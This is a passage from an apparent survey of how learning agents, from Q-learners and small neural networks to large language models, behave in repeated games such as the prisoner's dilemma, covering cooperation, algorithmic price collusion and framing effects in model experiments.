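More forgiving strategies require more patient players to sustain cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation if δ is below 2/3. *Win-stay, lose-shift* cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round, so it punishes a defection for only one round. Defecting once therefore earns 5 and then 1, which is worth more than the 3 and 3 from cooperating for every δ below 1, so with these payoffs two win-stay, lose-shift players are never in equilibrium.

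By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain many other arrangements in this game, as long as each player averages more than 1, the payoff a player can guarantee by always defecting. For example, one player could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every third round. The first would average 2 and the second 3.67, and neither would gain by deviating if the other responded by defecting permanently. Always defecting also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are, so the theorem does not predict what two learners will do.

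Repetition does not sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so neither can reward the other for cooperating in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### What a very small network can represent

A network can cooperate with only one unit, a *perceptron*, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. It can play tit-for-tat with only the other player's last move as input. To play grim trigger, it can take the number of defections so far as input and cooperate if that number is below one half.

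In *Perceptrons Play the Repeated Prisoners-Dilemma*, the economist In-Koo Cho (1995) proved a folk theorem for players whose strategies are perceptrons of the simplest kind, provided that mutual cooperation is efficient, meaning that no other outcome helps one player without hurting the other. His *Bounded rationality, neural network and folk theorem in repeated games with discounting* extends the result to two-player games in general, using networks of at most seven units, each performing an elementary operation such as taking a maximum or applying a threshold. *Neural networks for encoding and adapting in dynamic economies*, a survey by Cho and Sargent (1996), also covers such networks. Spiliopoulos summarises their results as showing that a single perceptron can support every payoff in the repeated dilemma that rests on credible threats.

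A single perceptron cannot represent every simple strategy, though. Suppose its inputs are the two players' last moves, coded as +1 for cooperation and −1 for defection, and it cooperates when the weighted sum of these inputs plus a constant is positive. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates when the last moves match and defects when they differ. The two matching cases have opposite inputs, so adding their totals cancels the weighted parts and leaves twice the constant, which must therefore be positive. By the same reasoning, the two cases in which the moves differ require a negative constant. A network therefore needs a hidden layer to play this strategy from these inputs.

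Economists earlier modelled limited players as *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Always defecting takes one state, while tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift take two each. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) shows that each type of machine can play strategies that the other cannot. A perceptron that receives running totals can cooperate as long as the opponent has cooperated in at least half of all rounds, but an automaton playing this strategy in an endless game would need ever more states to keep count.

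Cooperation becomes harder to sustain when players prefer simpler machines. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), players care first about their average payoff and, between machines that earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states. Two grim-trigger machines that cooperate forever never use their punishment state, so each player would rather remove it. But if one player does, the other can defect without being punished. Rubinstein proved that steady cooperation cannot survive if players may replace their machines at any stage.

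The players can sustain an arrangement in which one defects while the other cooperates, and then they swap roles. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate refuses, the other keeps defecting until that player cooperates. This punishment relies on a state that the machine already uses to take turns, so neither player can save a state by dropping it. With the payoffs above, both players would average 2.5 instead of 3.

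A limit on complexity can have the opposite effect from a cost. *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman, 1998) showed that limiting the size of the machines can make cooperation an equilibrium even when the number of rounds is fixed. In the simplest case, a machine has fewer states than there are rounds, so it cannot count to the last round while both players cooperate, and therefore cannot cooperate until then and defect only at the end.

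Gradient descent does not penalize a network for unused weights, so Rubinstein's result does not apply directly. But while two networks always cooperate, neither is trained on punishing defection, and later training could weaken that response without reducing either network's payoff.

### A fixed opponent and a learning one

An early experiment separated the difficulty of the game from the difficulty of the opponent. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used *Q-learning*, in which a player estimates the total future payoff from each action in each situation. After every round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

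new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

Some learners kept the estimates in a table indexed by the last few moves. Others used a recurrent network, which can in theory remember moves from arbitrarily long ago. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had difficulty against another learner. Those with tables, longer histories and longer periods of exploration did best.

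The same kinds of learner found the best reply to tit-for-tat, so a lack of capacity does not fully explain the trouble they had playing each other. Tit-for-tat rewards cooperation throughout the game, whereas a new learner may not reward it at all, and its behaviour also changes during training.

### Why independent gradient learners defect

In one version of the dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied players who respond only to the other player's last move. Each cooperates with one probability after the other player cooperates and with another after the other player defects. The difference between these two probabilities, r, measures how strongly the player reciprocates.

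If the first player cooperates 1 percentage point more often in the long run, the second cooperates r points more often, where r is the second player's reciprocity. The first player therefore pays c and gets back b × r. Its payoff rises with cooperation only if

r > c/b

With b = 2 and c = 1, a player has reason to cooperate only if the other player is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. If both probabilities are drawn at random, only one player in eight meets this condition, so most learners begin by moving towards defection. A player who always defects does so regardless of what the other player does (r = 0), which gives the other no reason to cooperate. Small learning steps cannot take the pair out of mutual defection.

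Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found this outcome in the same game, with 2 subtracted from every payoff. Their players could respond to both players' last moves, and δ was 0.96, far above the minimum at which grim trigger sustains cooperation. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent gradient learners averaged −1.98 per player per round, close to the −2 from mutual defection and well below the −1 from mutual cooperation. The result was the same whether the learners had exact gradients or estimated them from play, so noise in the estimates did not cause the defection.

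### Taking the other player's learning into account

An independent learner treats its opponent as fixed during each step. Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, instead assumes that the opponent is about to take a gradient step of its own. It adds a second term to the learner's update:

change in own weights = step size × [slope of own payoff + η × (effect of the opponent's weights on own payoff) × (effect of own weights on the opponent's slope)]

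Here η is the size of the opponent's expected step. The first term is ordinary payoff maximisation, and the second favours changes that lead the opponent to learn behaviour that benefits the learner.

Wolfe and Plotkin's condition shows why this encourages reciprocity. With b = 2 and c = 1, the opponent has an incentive to learn to defect against a player whose r is 0.4 and to cooperate with one whose r is 0.6. An independent learner doesn't account for the benefit of moving from 0.4 to 0.6, because it arrives only after the opponent has learned, whereas LOLA accounts for it in advance.

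| Both players use | Matches tit-for-tat | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Independent learning, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The 20% figure for independent learners cannot be the share of pairs that cooperated, since that would have raised their average payoff to about −1.8. Judging by the payoffs, which are the clearer measure, LOLA pairs cooperated most of the time.

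A player also gains by adopting LOLA unilaterally. Against an independent learner, a LOLA learner earned −1.28, while another independent learner earned −1.99. Against a LOLA learner, switching from independent learning to LOLA raised a player's payoff from −1.54 to −1.04.

These players had only five adjustable probabilities each, but Foerster and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid to collect red and blue coins. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA networks took were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when the networks had to estimate the opponent's weights from its behaviour, so much of the method's success depended on access to those weights,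 which real opponents would rarely share.

LOLA is now of interest mainly because it started a larger field. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides its successors into methods that build the opponent's update into their own, as LOLA does, and methods that learn from experience how their actions affect the opponent's learning. Researchers have since applied the second kind to language models.

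### Cooperation from a mixed pool of opponents

More recent work suggests that deep networks can learn to cooperate without any special term, if they train against the right opponents. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent networks with 128 hidden units on games of 100 rounds, again with b = 2 and c = 1. Each network improved only its own payoff. They compared three arrangements, with ten runs of each:

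- **Mixed pool:** half of a network's games were against another learning network and half against fixed players with random strategies. The network had to work out from the moves which kind it faced.
- **Learners only:** the network met only another learning network.
- **Labelled opponents:** the pool was mixed, but the network was told at the start who its opponent was.

Networks in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other, and those in the other two arrangements ended in mutual defection. This held for two learning algorithms.

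To find out why, Weis and colleagues built up the process in stages. A network trained only against random fixed players learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to a good reply. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, making cooperation the frozen network's best response while keeping the larger share of the payoff. When two extorting networks trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With one of the algorithms, however, some of these pairs later went back to defecting.

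The labelled arrangement supports this explanation. A network that knows it is facing another learner does not need to adapt during the game, so the other network has nothing to exploit and no reason to cooperate. Both networks did worse when they had this information about their opponent.

Strictly speaking, the cooperating networks were not in equilibrium. With exactly 100 rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round, and a network that cooperates to the end could gain by defecting in the last one. Weis and colleagues treat the game as an approximation of an endless one because networks this small do not make use of the fixed ending. This limitation may help the networks cooperate, as the players' limitations do in Neyman's theorem.

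Differences in learning rate can also help learners cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners who all played one another, with the same ratio of cost to benefit. The population ended up always defecting when everyone had the same learning rate, but when the rates varied widely around the same average, it reached *generous tit-for-tat*, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

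In both populations, players first stopped forgiving defections. The outcome then depended on how many of them still returned cooperation. Slow learners had kept more of their initial reciprocity, so the others gained by cooperating. As forgiveness recovered, r fell until it reached c/b, where nobody gains by cooperating more or less. Wolfe and Plotkin's players each have two adjustable numbers and know their exact gradients, so networks may behave differently. But the learners in both populations were equally selfish and short-sighted, so neither trait is enough to explain defection.

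### Q-learners that cooperate

Q-learners sometimes stop defecting too. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a learner that plays against a copy of itself and remembers one round. If the payoffs are suitable and the learner is patient enough, each of three strategies is an equilibrium when both players use it: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift.

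Bertrand and colleagues proved that a pair of learners can move from mutual defection to cooperation if their initial estimates for cooperating are high enough. Mutual defection then turns out worse than the estimate for cooperating, so the learners try cooperation. Because the two players share one set of estimates, they usually switch together, and a learner that tries cooperation rarely meets a defector. Two independent learners would not have this protection. Bertrand and colleagues also observed similar cooperation with deep Q-learning, where the initial estimates come from random weights and are harder to control.

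Learners that never stop exploring do not settle on any strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measured how much time two tabular learners spent on each strategy. An equilibrium lasts longer when the best action is worth much more than the alternative, because random errors in the learners' estimates are then less likely to reverse the ranking. In simulations, this difference in value predicted well when the learners would spend more time on cooperation than on defection.

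People still tend to cooperate more than learning algorithms do. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with tabular Q-learners in 12 versions of the repeated dilemma. With the algorithms' standard settings, people cooperated more in all 12, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Algorithms that explored more cooperated more than people when both patience and the reward for cooperating were very high.

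Some of the algorithms' cooperation was a mistake. Certain pairs learned to cooperate only after both had defected, so they alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs at the start of this section, each player would earn 3 and 1 in turn, but either could earn 5 and 1 in turn by always defecting while the other kept its strategy. The alternating strategy disappeared when Kasberger and colleagues had the learners change partners within larger groups.

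### High prices: punishment or a missed opportunity

The same question matters in markets, where cooperation between sellers means high prices for buyers. In simulations, two Q-learning sellers often end up charging well above the single-round equilibrium price. If one seller is forced to undercut the other, the rival lowers its price too, and then both return to the high price. Economists have read this as punishment of the kind that sustains a cartel. Another explanation, which some researchers call "spurious" collusion, is that the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would pay. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes this explanation and finds that its own sellers never learn the value of undercutting.

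Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the two explanations on 1,024 pairs of tabular learners. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the single-round equilibrium price to the monopoly price. Nearly every pair showed the familiar reaction to undercutting, and a one-round price cut lost money in 92% of them.

They then froze each seller's strategy and calculated which sequence of prices would be the best reply to it. This reply raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the pairs at least one seller could have gained. In 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after the other seller was forced to raise its own, so it was not reacting only to undercutting. When sellers from different pairs were matched without further learning, the amount by which prices exceeded equilibrium shrank by 80%.

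High prices in these pairs therefore depended on a failure to find the best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could write working punishment strategies into the table by hand, so the failure was not due to the table's size.

Evidence on deep networks is less complete. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), deep Q-networks also lowered their prices after a forced deviation and then returned to high ones, but the tabular results show that this pattern alone does not establish deterrence. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) provides stronger evidence from ten pairs of deep networks that trade in a simulated financial market. The deviating trader lost more from the punishment than it would otherwise have gained by deviating, while the punisher lost little. This is evidence of deterrence, but only against the deviation tested. A stronger test would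 freeze one network and train a new one against it, as Weis and colleagues did, to see whether the new network finds a profitable deviation.

### An equilibrium that is also a failure to learn

Mutual defection has the opposite problem from the high prices: neither player is missing a better reply. To see what the pair is missing, suppose the players choose between grim trigger and always defecting for the whole game. With δ = 0.9 and the payoffs from the start of this section, the average payoffs per round, weighted by the discount factor, are:

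| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. Both grim trigger and always defecting are equilibria. A player who switches alone from defection to grim trigger loses 0.1, while one who switches alone from grim trigger to defection loses 1.6, so the cooperative equilibrium is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. A player should choose grim trigger if there is more than about a 6% chance that the other player will too.

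Gradient learners tend to end in defection because they start near random play, where the opponent's moves hardly depend on their own. The best reply to such an opponent is to defect, and each step towards defection raises a learner's payoff if the opponent's strategy doesn't change. Once both players always defect, neither has any regret, because cooperating alone would only lower a player's payoff.

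More training would not change how the two networks play, and a larger network would not find a better reply because none exists. The pair failed because, during training, each network adapted to an opponent that did not yet reciprocate, and neither accounted for how its own behaviour affected what the other would learn.

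## Language models in repeated games

The networks in the previous sections learned a game by playing it, but a large language model has already finished training when it is given a payoff table. Its developers first train it to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This training usually includes little or no play against others.

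A researcher has a language model play a game by describing the payoffs in a written *prompt* and asking for an action. In a repeated game, the researcher adds each round's moves and payoffs to the prompt and asks again. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so it learns about its opponent only *in context*, from the record in the prompt. It keeps none of this when a new game begins with a fresh prompt.

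Some models answer immediately, while *reasoning models* first write out intermediate steps, so they can use more computation on a harder game. Both kinds normally draw each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called *temperature* controls how spread out that distribution is.

In the earlier experiments, the payoffs determined the training objective, but a language model receives them only as text in the prompt. Whether it tries to maximize its payoff depends on its training and on how the prompt presents the game.

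### Dominated actions and levels of reasoning

Recent models seldom choose a dominated action when given only the payoffs. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on one-shot games. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas presented only as payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average.

Models can also reason through many levels if they know how their opponent reasons. Many games cannot measure this, because several levels lead to the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces four games in which each level up to at least the ninth leads to a different action. In one of them, two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points. A player gets 24 extra points for being exactly 2 below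 the other, or 8 extra for being exactly 1 below. If a level-0 player picks 70, a level-1 player picks 68, a level-2 player picks 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models stayed accurate at depths far beyond what people usually reach. Their errors came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, not from getting a best reply wrong.

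The models were much less accurate when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves than when they already knew it. Some errors were unavoidable because the opponents made noisy best replies. In the number game, a level-1 opponent picks 68 only about 10% of the time at the noisiest setting. But Zhang and Sarkar's main comparison uses the least noisy setting, where that opponent picks 68 about 96% of the time.

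### Working out a mixed strategy without playing it

Language models show a different weakness in games that call for mixed strategies. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six current models on a single round of asymmetric matching pennies. Three were open-weight models and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None is its developer's strongest model. The payoffs below are multiples of a hypothetical base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000.

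| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time and the column player chooses Left an eighth of the time. Foster also replaced the prize of 8 with 2 or 4, which changes only the column player's equilibrium strategy.

With a prize of 8, the reasoning models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as the row player. People chose it 96% of the time in the 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt that Foster adapted. Top is also the level-1 choice, since its payoffs add up to 9 and Bottom's to 3. With a prize of 2, each row's payoffs add up to 3, and the models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first.

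The models could often calculate the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of their reasoning at the higher prizes. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Haiku as the column player, the model worked out the equilibrium mix, then argued for a single action. In one reply, the model wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

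In a single game, this is not a mistake in itself, because every action in the equilibrium mix earns the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. Top was even the best reply to some of the models in the column role. For example, Luna chose Left 23% of the time when the prize was 8, so Top earns 2.6 on average against it and Bottom earns 1.8. It is a weakness against an opponent who has watched one copy of a model, because the other copies tend to make the same choice and the opponent can predict them.

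Foster then removed the strategic problem by telling the models which probabilities to use, such as 1/3 for one letter and 2/3 for the other, so they only had to randomise. With reasoning switched on, four of the six always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal, and the other two nearly always did. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. A likely explanation is that a chain of reasoning ends in a recommendation, which makes the final token almost certain.

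Showing the models their own previous choices didn't produce random play either. When told to choose evenly, Gemma 4 picked each letter exactly five times in each of its 48 ten-choice sequences. Most of the models switched letters nearly every time, which gives the right average but is easy to predict.

A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 reduced the average error from 15–19 points to 1–3. Metzler's networks had also been unable to play mixed strategies without random inputs.

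In the game, however, the models could choose whether to use the tool. Haiku and Luna used it in most games, and Foster found no reliable way for an opponent to profit from their play. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of games with a prize of 2 but in only 7% of those with larger prizes. Against Gemma 4 and the three remaining models, an informed opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

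### Cooperation over ten rounds

Models differ far more in whether they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, most for ten rounds. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the previous section, and the prompt gave the number of rounds, so defection in every round is the only equilibrium outcome.

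Across several cooperation games combined, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These overall rates are hard to compare because the larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the cheaper ones also played each other. First-round choices are a fairer comparison, since no opponent has moved yet.

| Model | Cooperates in round 1 | Cooperates in round 10 | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
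|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern of play is close to the best reply to tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. That reply earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. GPT-5 Nano plays the equilibrium action, defection, almost every time, which against tit-for-tat would earn 18 points fewer than the best reply.

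When Opus 4.6 cooperates with a cooperator in the last round, it gives up 2 points, a normalised regret of 0.4. According to Affonso, people cooperate in only about 10% to 20% of final rounds. The drop in Opus's cooperation rate from nearly 100% to 57% is not good evidence that the model plans for the end of the game, because some of its opponents always defected and it would have stopped cooperating with them much earlier.

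Newer models do not consistently play closer to equilibrium than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash.

Affonso reports that the models came close to the mixed equilibrium in repeated matching pennies. This seems to contradict Foster, but overall frequencies can match the equilibrium even when play is predictable. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) describe games in which both players alternated between heads and tails, so each used both actions equally often, yet the same player won every round.

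### GPT-4 and the partner that took turns

Much of this research follows *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). Akata and colleagues tested five models that are now old (GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2). The models played each other for ten rounds in every type of 2×2 game from six families, and each was scored by the share of the highest possible payoff it earned. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 87% in the prisoner's dilemma family but only 80% in the family that includes the battle of the sexes.

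Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 8 if they both cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. One opponent was programmed to defect in the first round and cooperate in the other nine. Against this opponent, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected for the rest of the game. It did the same when Akata and colleagues changed the letters for the actions, the order of the options or the story around the game.

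This unforgiving play was nearly the best reply. GPT-4 earned 90 points, whereas it would have earned 72 by forgiving the opponent. Defecting from the start would have earned the maximum of 95, and GPT-4 did this when the prompt included the opponent's plan. When the prompt included a note that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again.

GPT-4 coordinated poorly in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players each choose football or ballet and score nothing unless they match. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. People often solve this by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option and matched only half the time, so it scored 50 points over ten rounds instead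 of the 85 it would have scored by following the pattern.

GPT-4 detected the pattern in the program's moves but did not use it when choosing its own. When asked to predict the program's next move, it was correct from round 5 onwards. When it observed a game between two other players, its predictions were correct from round 3. Akata and colleagues then had it predict the other player's move before each choice, and it alternated from round 5.

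In one experiment, 195 people played the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4. When GPT-4 predicted the person's move before choosing its own, people scored about 0.7 points more per round in the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly change.

The remedy added a step of computation that used information GPT-4 already had, with no new weights or training. Reasoning models often take such a step without being prompted to, so GPT-4's failure is a poor guide to what current models would do.

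### Human habits, applied more rigidly

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated two experiments, originally run on people, with six language models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all six.

The first experiment used rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. In a tie, each player gets 2. The winner usually gets 3 and the loser 1, but when rock beats scissors, the winner gets 4 and the loser 0. The equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models used the three actions about equally. If both players do this, each has a normalised regret of about 0.08, because rock would earn more. The models may have played this way partly because their prompt didn't include the exact payoffs, only that winning pays more than tying and tying more than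 losing. They had to learn the exact payoffs from feedback.

Moves depended on the previous round's result for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. People's patterns varied, but many of the models mostly followed one, switching after a loss to the action their last move would have beaten (for example, from scissors to paper). GPT-4o and o1 did this after more than 70% of losses.

Zheng and colleagues also paired the models with two simple programs, each of which followed its main rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss. After a win, the first program's rule was to repeat its move, and the second's was to switch to the move it had just beaten. The models' habit worked against the first program but failed against the second. Suppose the program's rock has just beaten the model's scissors, and the model switches to paper. The model wins if the program repeats rock, but if the program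 switches to scissors, the model loses again and is likely to repeat the mistake.

On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than they lost against the program that repeated winning moves, but lost 6.4 more than they won against the second program. People won more rounds than they lost against both, by 2.0 against the first and 6.4 against the second. The models' better score against the first program is therefore weak evidence that they had worked out its rule. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost to the second program by an average of 20 rounds in 50-round games.

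The second experiment used a prisoner's dilemma with different chances of another round. Zheng and colleagues compared the models with people in an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó.

| What players know about the length | People cooperate | Models cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% |
| No chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| 1/2 chance of another round | 27% | 38% |
| 3/4 chance of another round | 38% | 38% |

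With these payoffs, two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.54. People cooperated more when the chance rose from 1/2 to 3/4, but the models did not. The models' choices also differed between two descriptions of the same one-round game. Merely mentioning the possibility of another round seems to have affected their choices more than its probability did.

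Results varied widely around these averages. Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time when there was no chance of another round, but 37.5% of the time when the prompt specified exactly one round. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either case. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes a similar rigidity, in which a model keeps one level of reasoning throughout a repeated game.

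### The same payoffs in different words

A story around the payoffs can affect a model's choice more than the payoffs themselves. Cobben and colleagues wrote 490 of their prisoner's dilemmas as high-stakes stories, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Both players cooperated in 47% of these stories, although the models had chosen the equilibrium in 91% of the games presented only as payoff tables. Models differed widely, with Claude 4.5 Opus cooperating in 98% of the stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

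Adding payoff numbers to the stories moved the models partway back toward equilibrium play. Across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, equilibrium choices rose by about 8 percentage points, and choices that were best for the two players together fell by about 11.

The story used to present a game may change the game itself, not just its description. An arms race, for example, also affects people who are not players, and a model that takes them into account has reasons to cooperate that are not in the payoff table.

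Changing the action names is a cleaner test, because it adds no consequences to the game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four older open-weight models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. When the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones cooperated every time. Renaming the actions "Circle" and "Square" reduced their cooperation rates to between 36% and 52%. Doubling every payoff and adding 1, with the original names, made little difference.

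They also converted the state after each layer of the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, into a provisional answer. With the original action names, this answer favoured defection for about the first three quarters of the layers, then swung to 95% cooperation before the last layer brought it back to 39%. The late swing disappeared with the neutral names. In a larger model, the last layer reversed much less of the swing, leaving cooperation at 82%.

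People respond to labels too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment in which people cooperated at different rates depending on whether the same dilemma had a community-oriented or market-oriented name. A model's sensitivity to wording is therefore not evidence that it reasons differently from people, but it does mean that a cooperation rate measured with one prompt may not hold with another.

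### Famous games and unfamiliar ones

The prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors appear in many textbooks, so a model may recall the answer instead of working it out. For example, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-8B defected almost every time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated about half the time when the prompt presented the same payoffs and action names as a neutral task. Zhang and Sarkar cite two further studies from 2026. In one, models performed worse when random payoff tables replaced named games. In the other, models kept playing the familiar strategy after new payoffs moved the equilibrium.

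Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested language models on new payoff tables, using 48 randomly generated 2×2 games with neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. In games where the equilibrium was mixed, no model played close to it. These were older models answering without reasoning, so the results are weak evidence of what current reasoning models can do.

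Zhang and Sarkar's games are better evidence on whether models succeed by memory. Their ring game was new, and they changed the payoffs of the older number game so that its published solution no longer worked. Recent models still reasoned accurately about opponents whose level of reasoning they knew, so memory cannot explain all of their success. It may explain more of it in bare prisoner's dilemmas, which a model can recognise from the order of the payoffs.

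*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses another safeguard, generating a new zero-sum payoff table each time. It asks the model to give probabilities for both players' actions, and the score depends on how much the players could gain by deviating from them. The model states a mixed strategy instead of choosing an action, so it is not penalised for an inability to randomise.

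### Values, goals and mistakes

Even in an unfamiliar game, a model may give up points by cooperating because its developer trained it to be helpful and considerate, rather than because it miscalculated. Affonso found that which developer made a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, and they often mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning.

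Comparing one-shot and repeated games helps separate a model's values from its strategy. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 9% of Cobben and colleagues' one-shot stories, but in 87% of first rounds in Affonso's repeated games. It seems to cooperate mainly when doing so can benefit it later. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in nearly all of the one-shot stories and in most final rounds of the repeated games, where it had nothing to gain from cooperating. This looks more like a preference for cooperation than a failure to see that defection gives a higher payoff.

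The source of such a preference is less clear. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the late swing towards cooperation even in a model that had not yet had the later stage of training, so ordinary text may be partly responsible. The later training also evidently does more than make models kinder. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models before and after that stage on how well they predicted human choices, not on how they played. The later training usually made predictions more accurate and closer to equilibrium for the 2,416 one-shot games from Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but it made predictions worse in 213 of 235 comparisons for repeated games.

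Regret is a meaningful measure only if the player is trying to maximise its payoffs. Foster's prompt described the prizes but did not tell the models to maximise them, and some replies used the two players' joint earnings to break a tie. Even when a prompt states the goal, its other wording may encourage a different one. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains two versions of the same ten-round dilemma, both with the stated goal of maximising one's own points. One version calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the other describes them as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. If a model plays the two versions differently, then stating the goal did not fully determine what the model tried to maximise.

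Zero-sum games avoid part of this problem. The players' joint earnings are fixed, so a model cannot raise them by being generous or use them to choose between equally good actions. If the model still plays badly when the actions have neutral labels, the payoff table is new and the goal is stated, the cause is much more likely to be faulty reasoning or an inability to randomise than it would be in the prisoner's dilemma.

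## When reasoning agents are proved to reach equilibrium

Two AI agents built by different companies usually haven't trained together, so they have to learn about each other from the moves they see, like the language models in the previous section. Economists have worked out conditions under which players who learn this way reach an equilibrium, and a recent paper applies their theory to language models.

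### How Bayesian players reach an equilibrium

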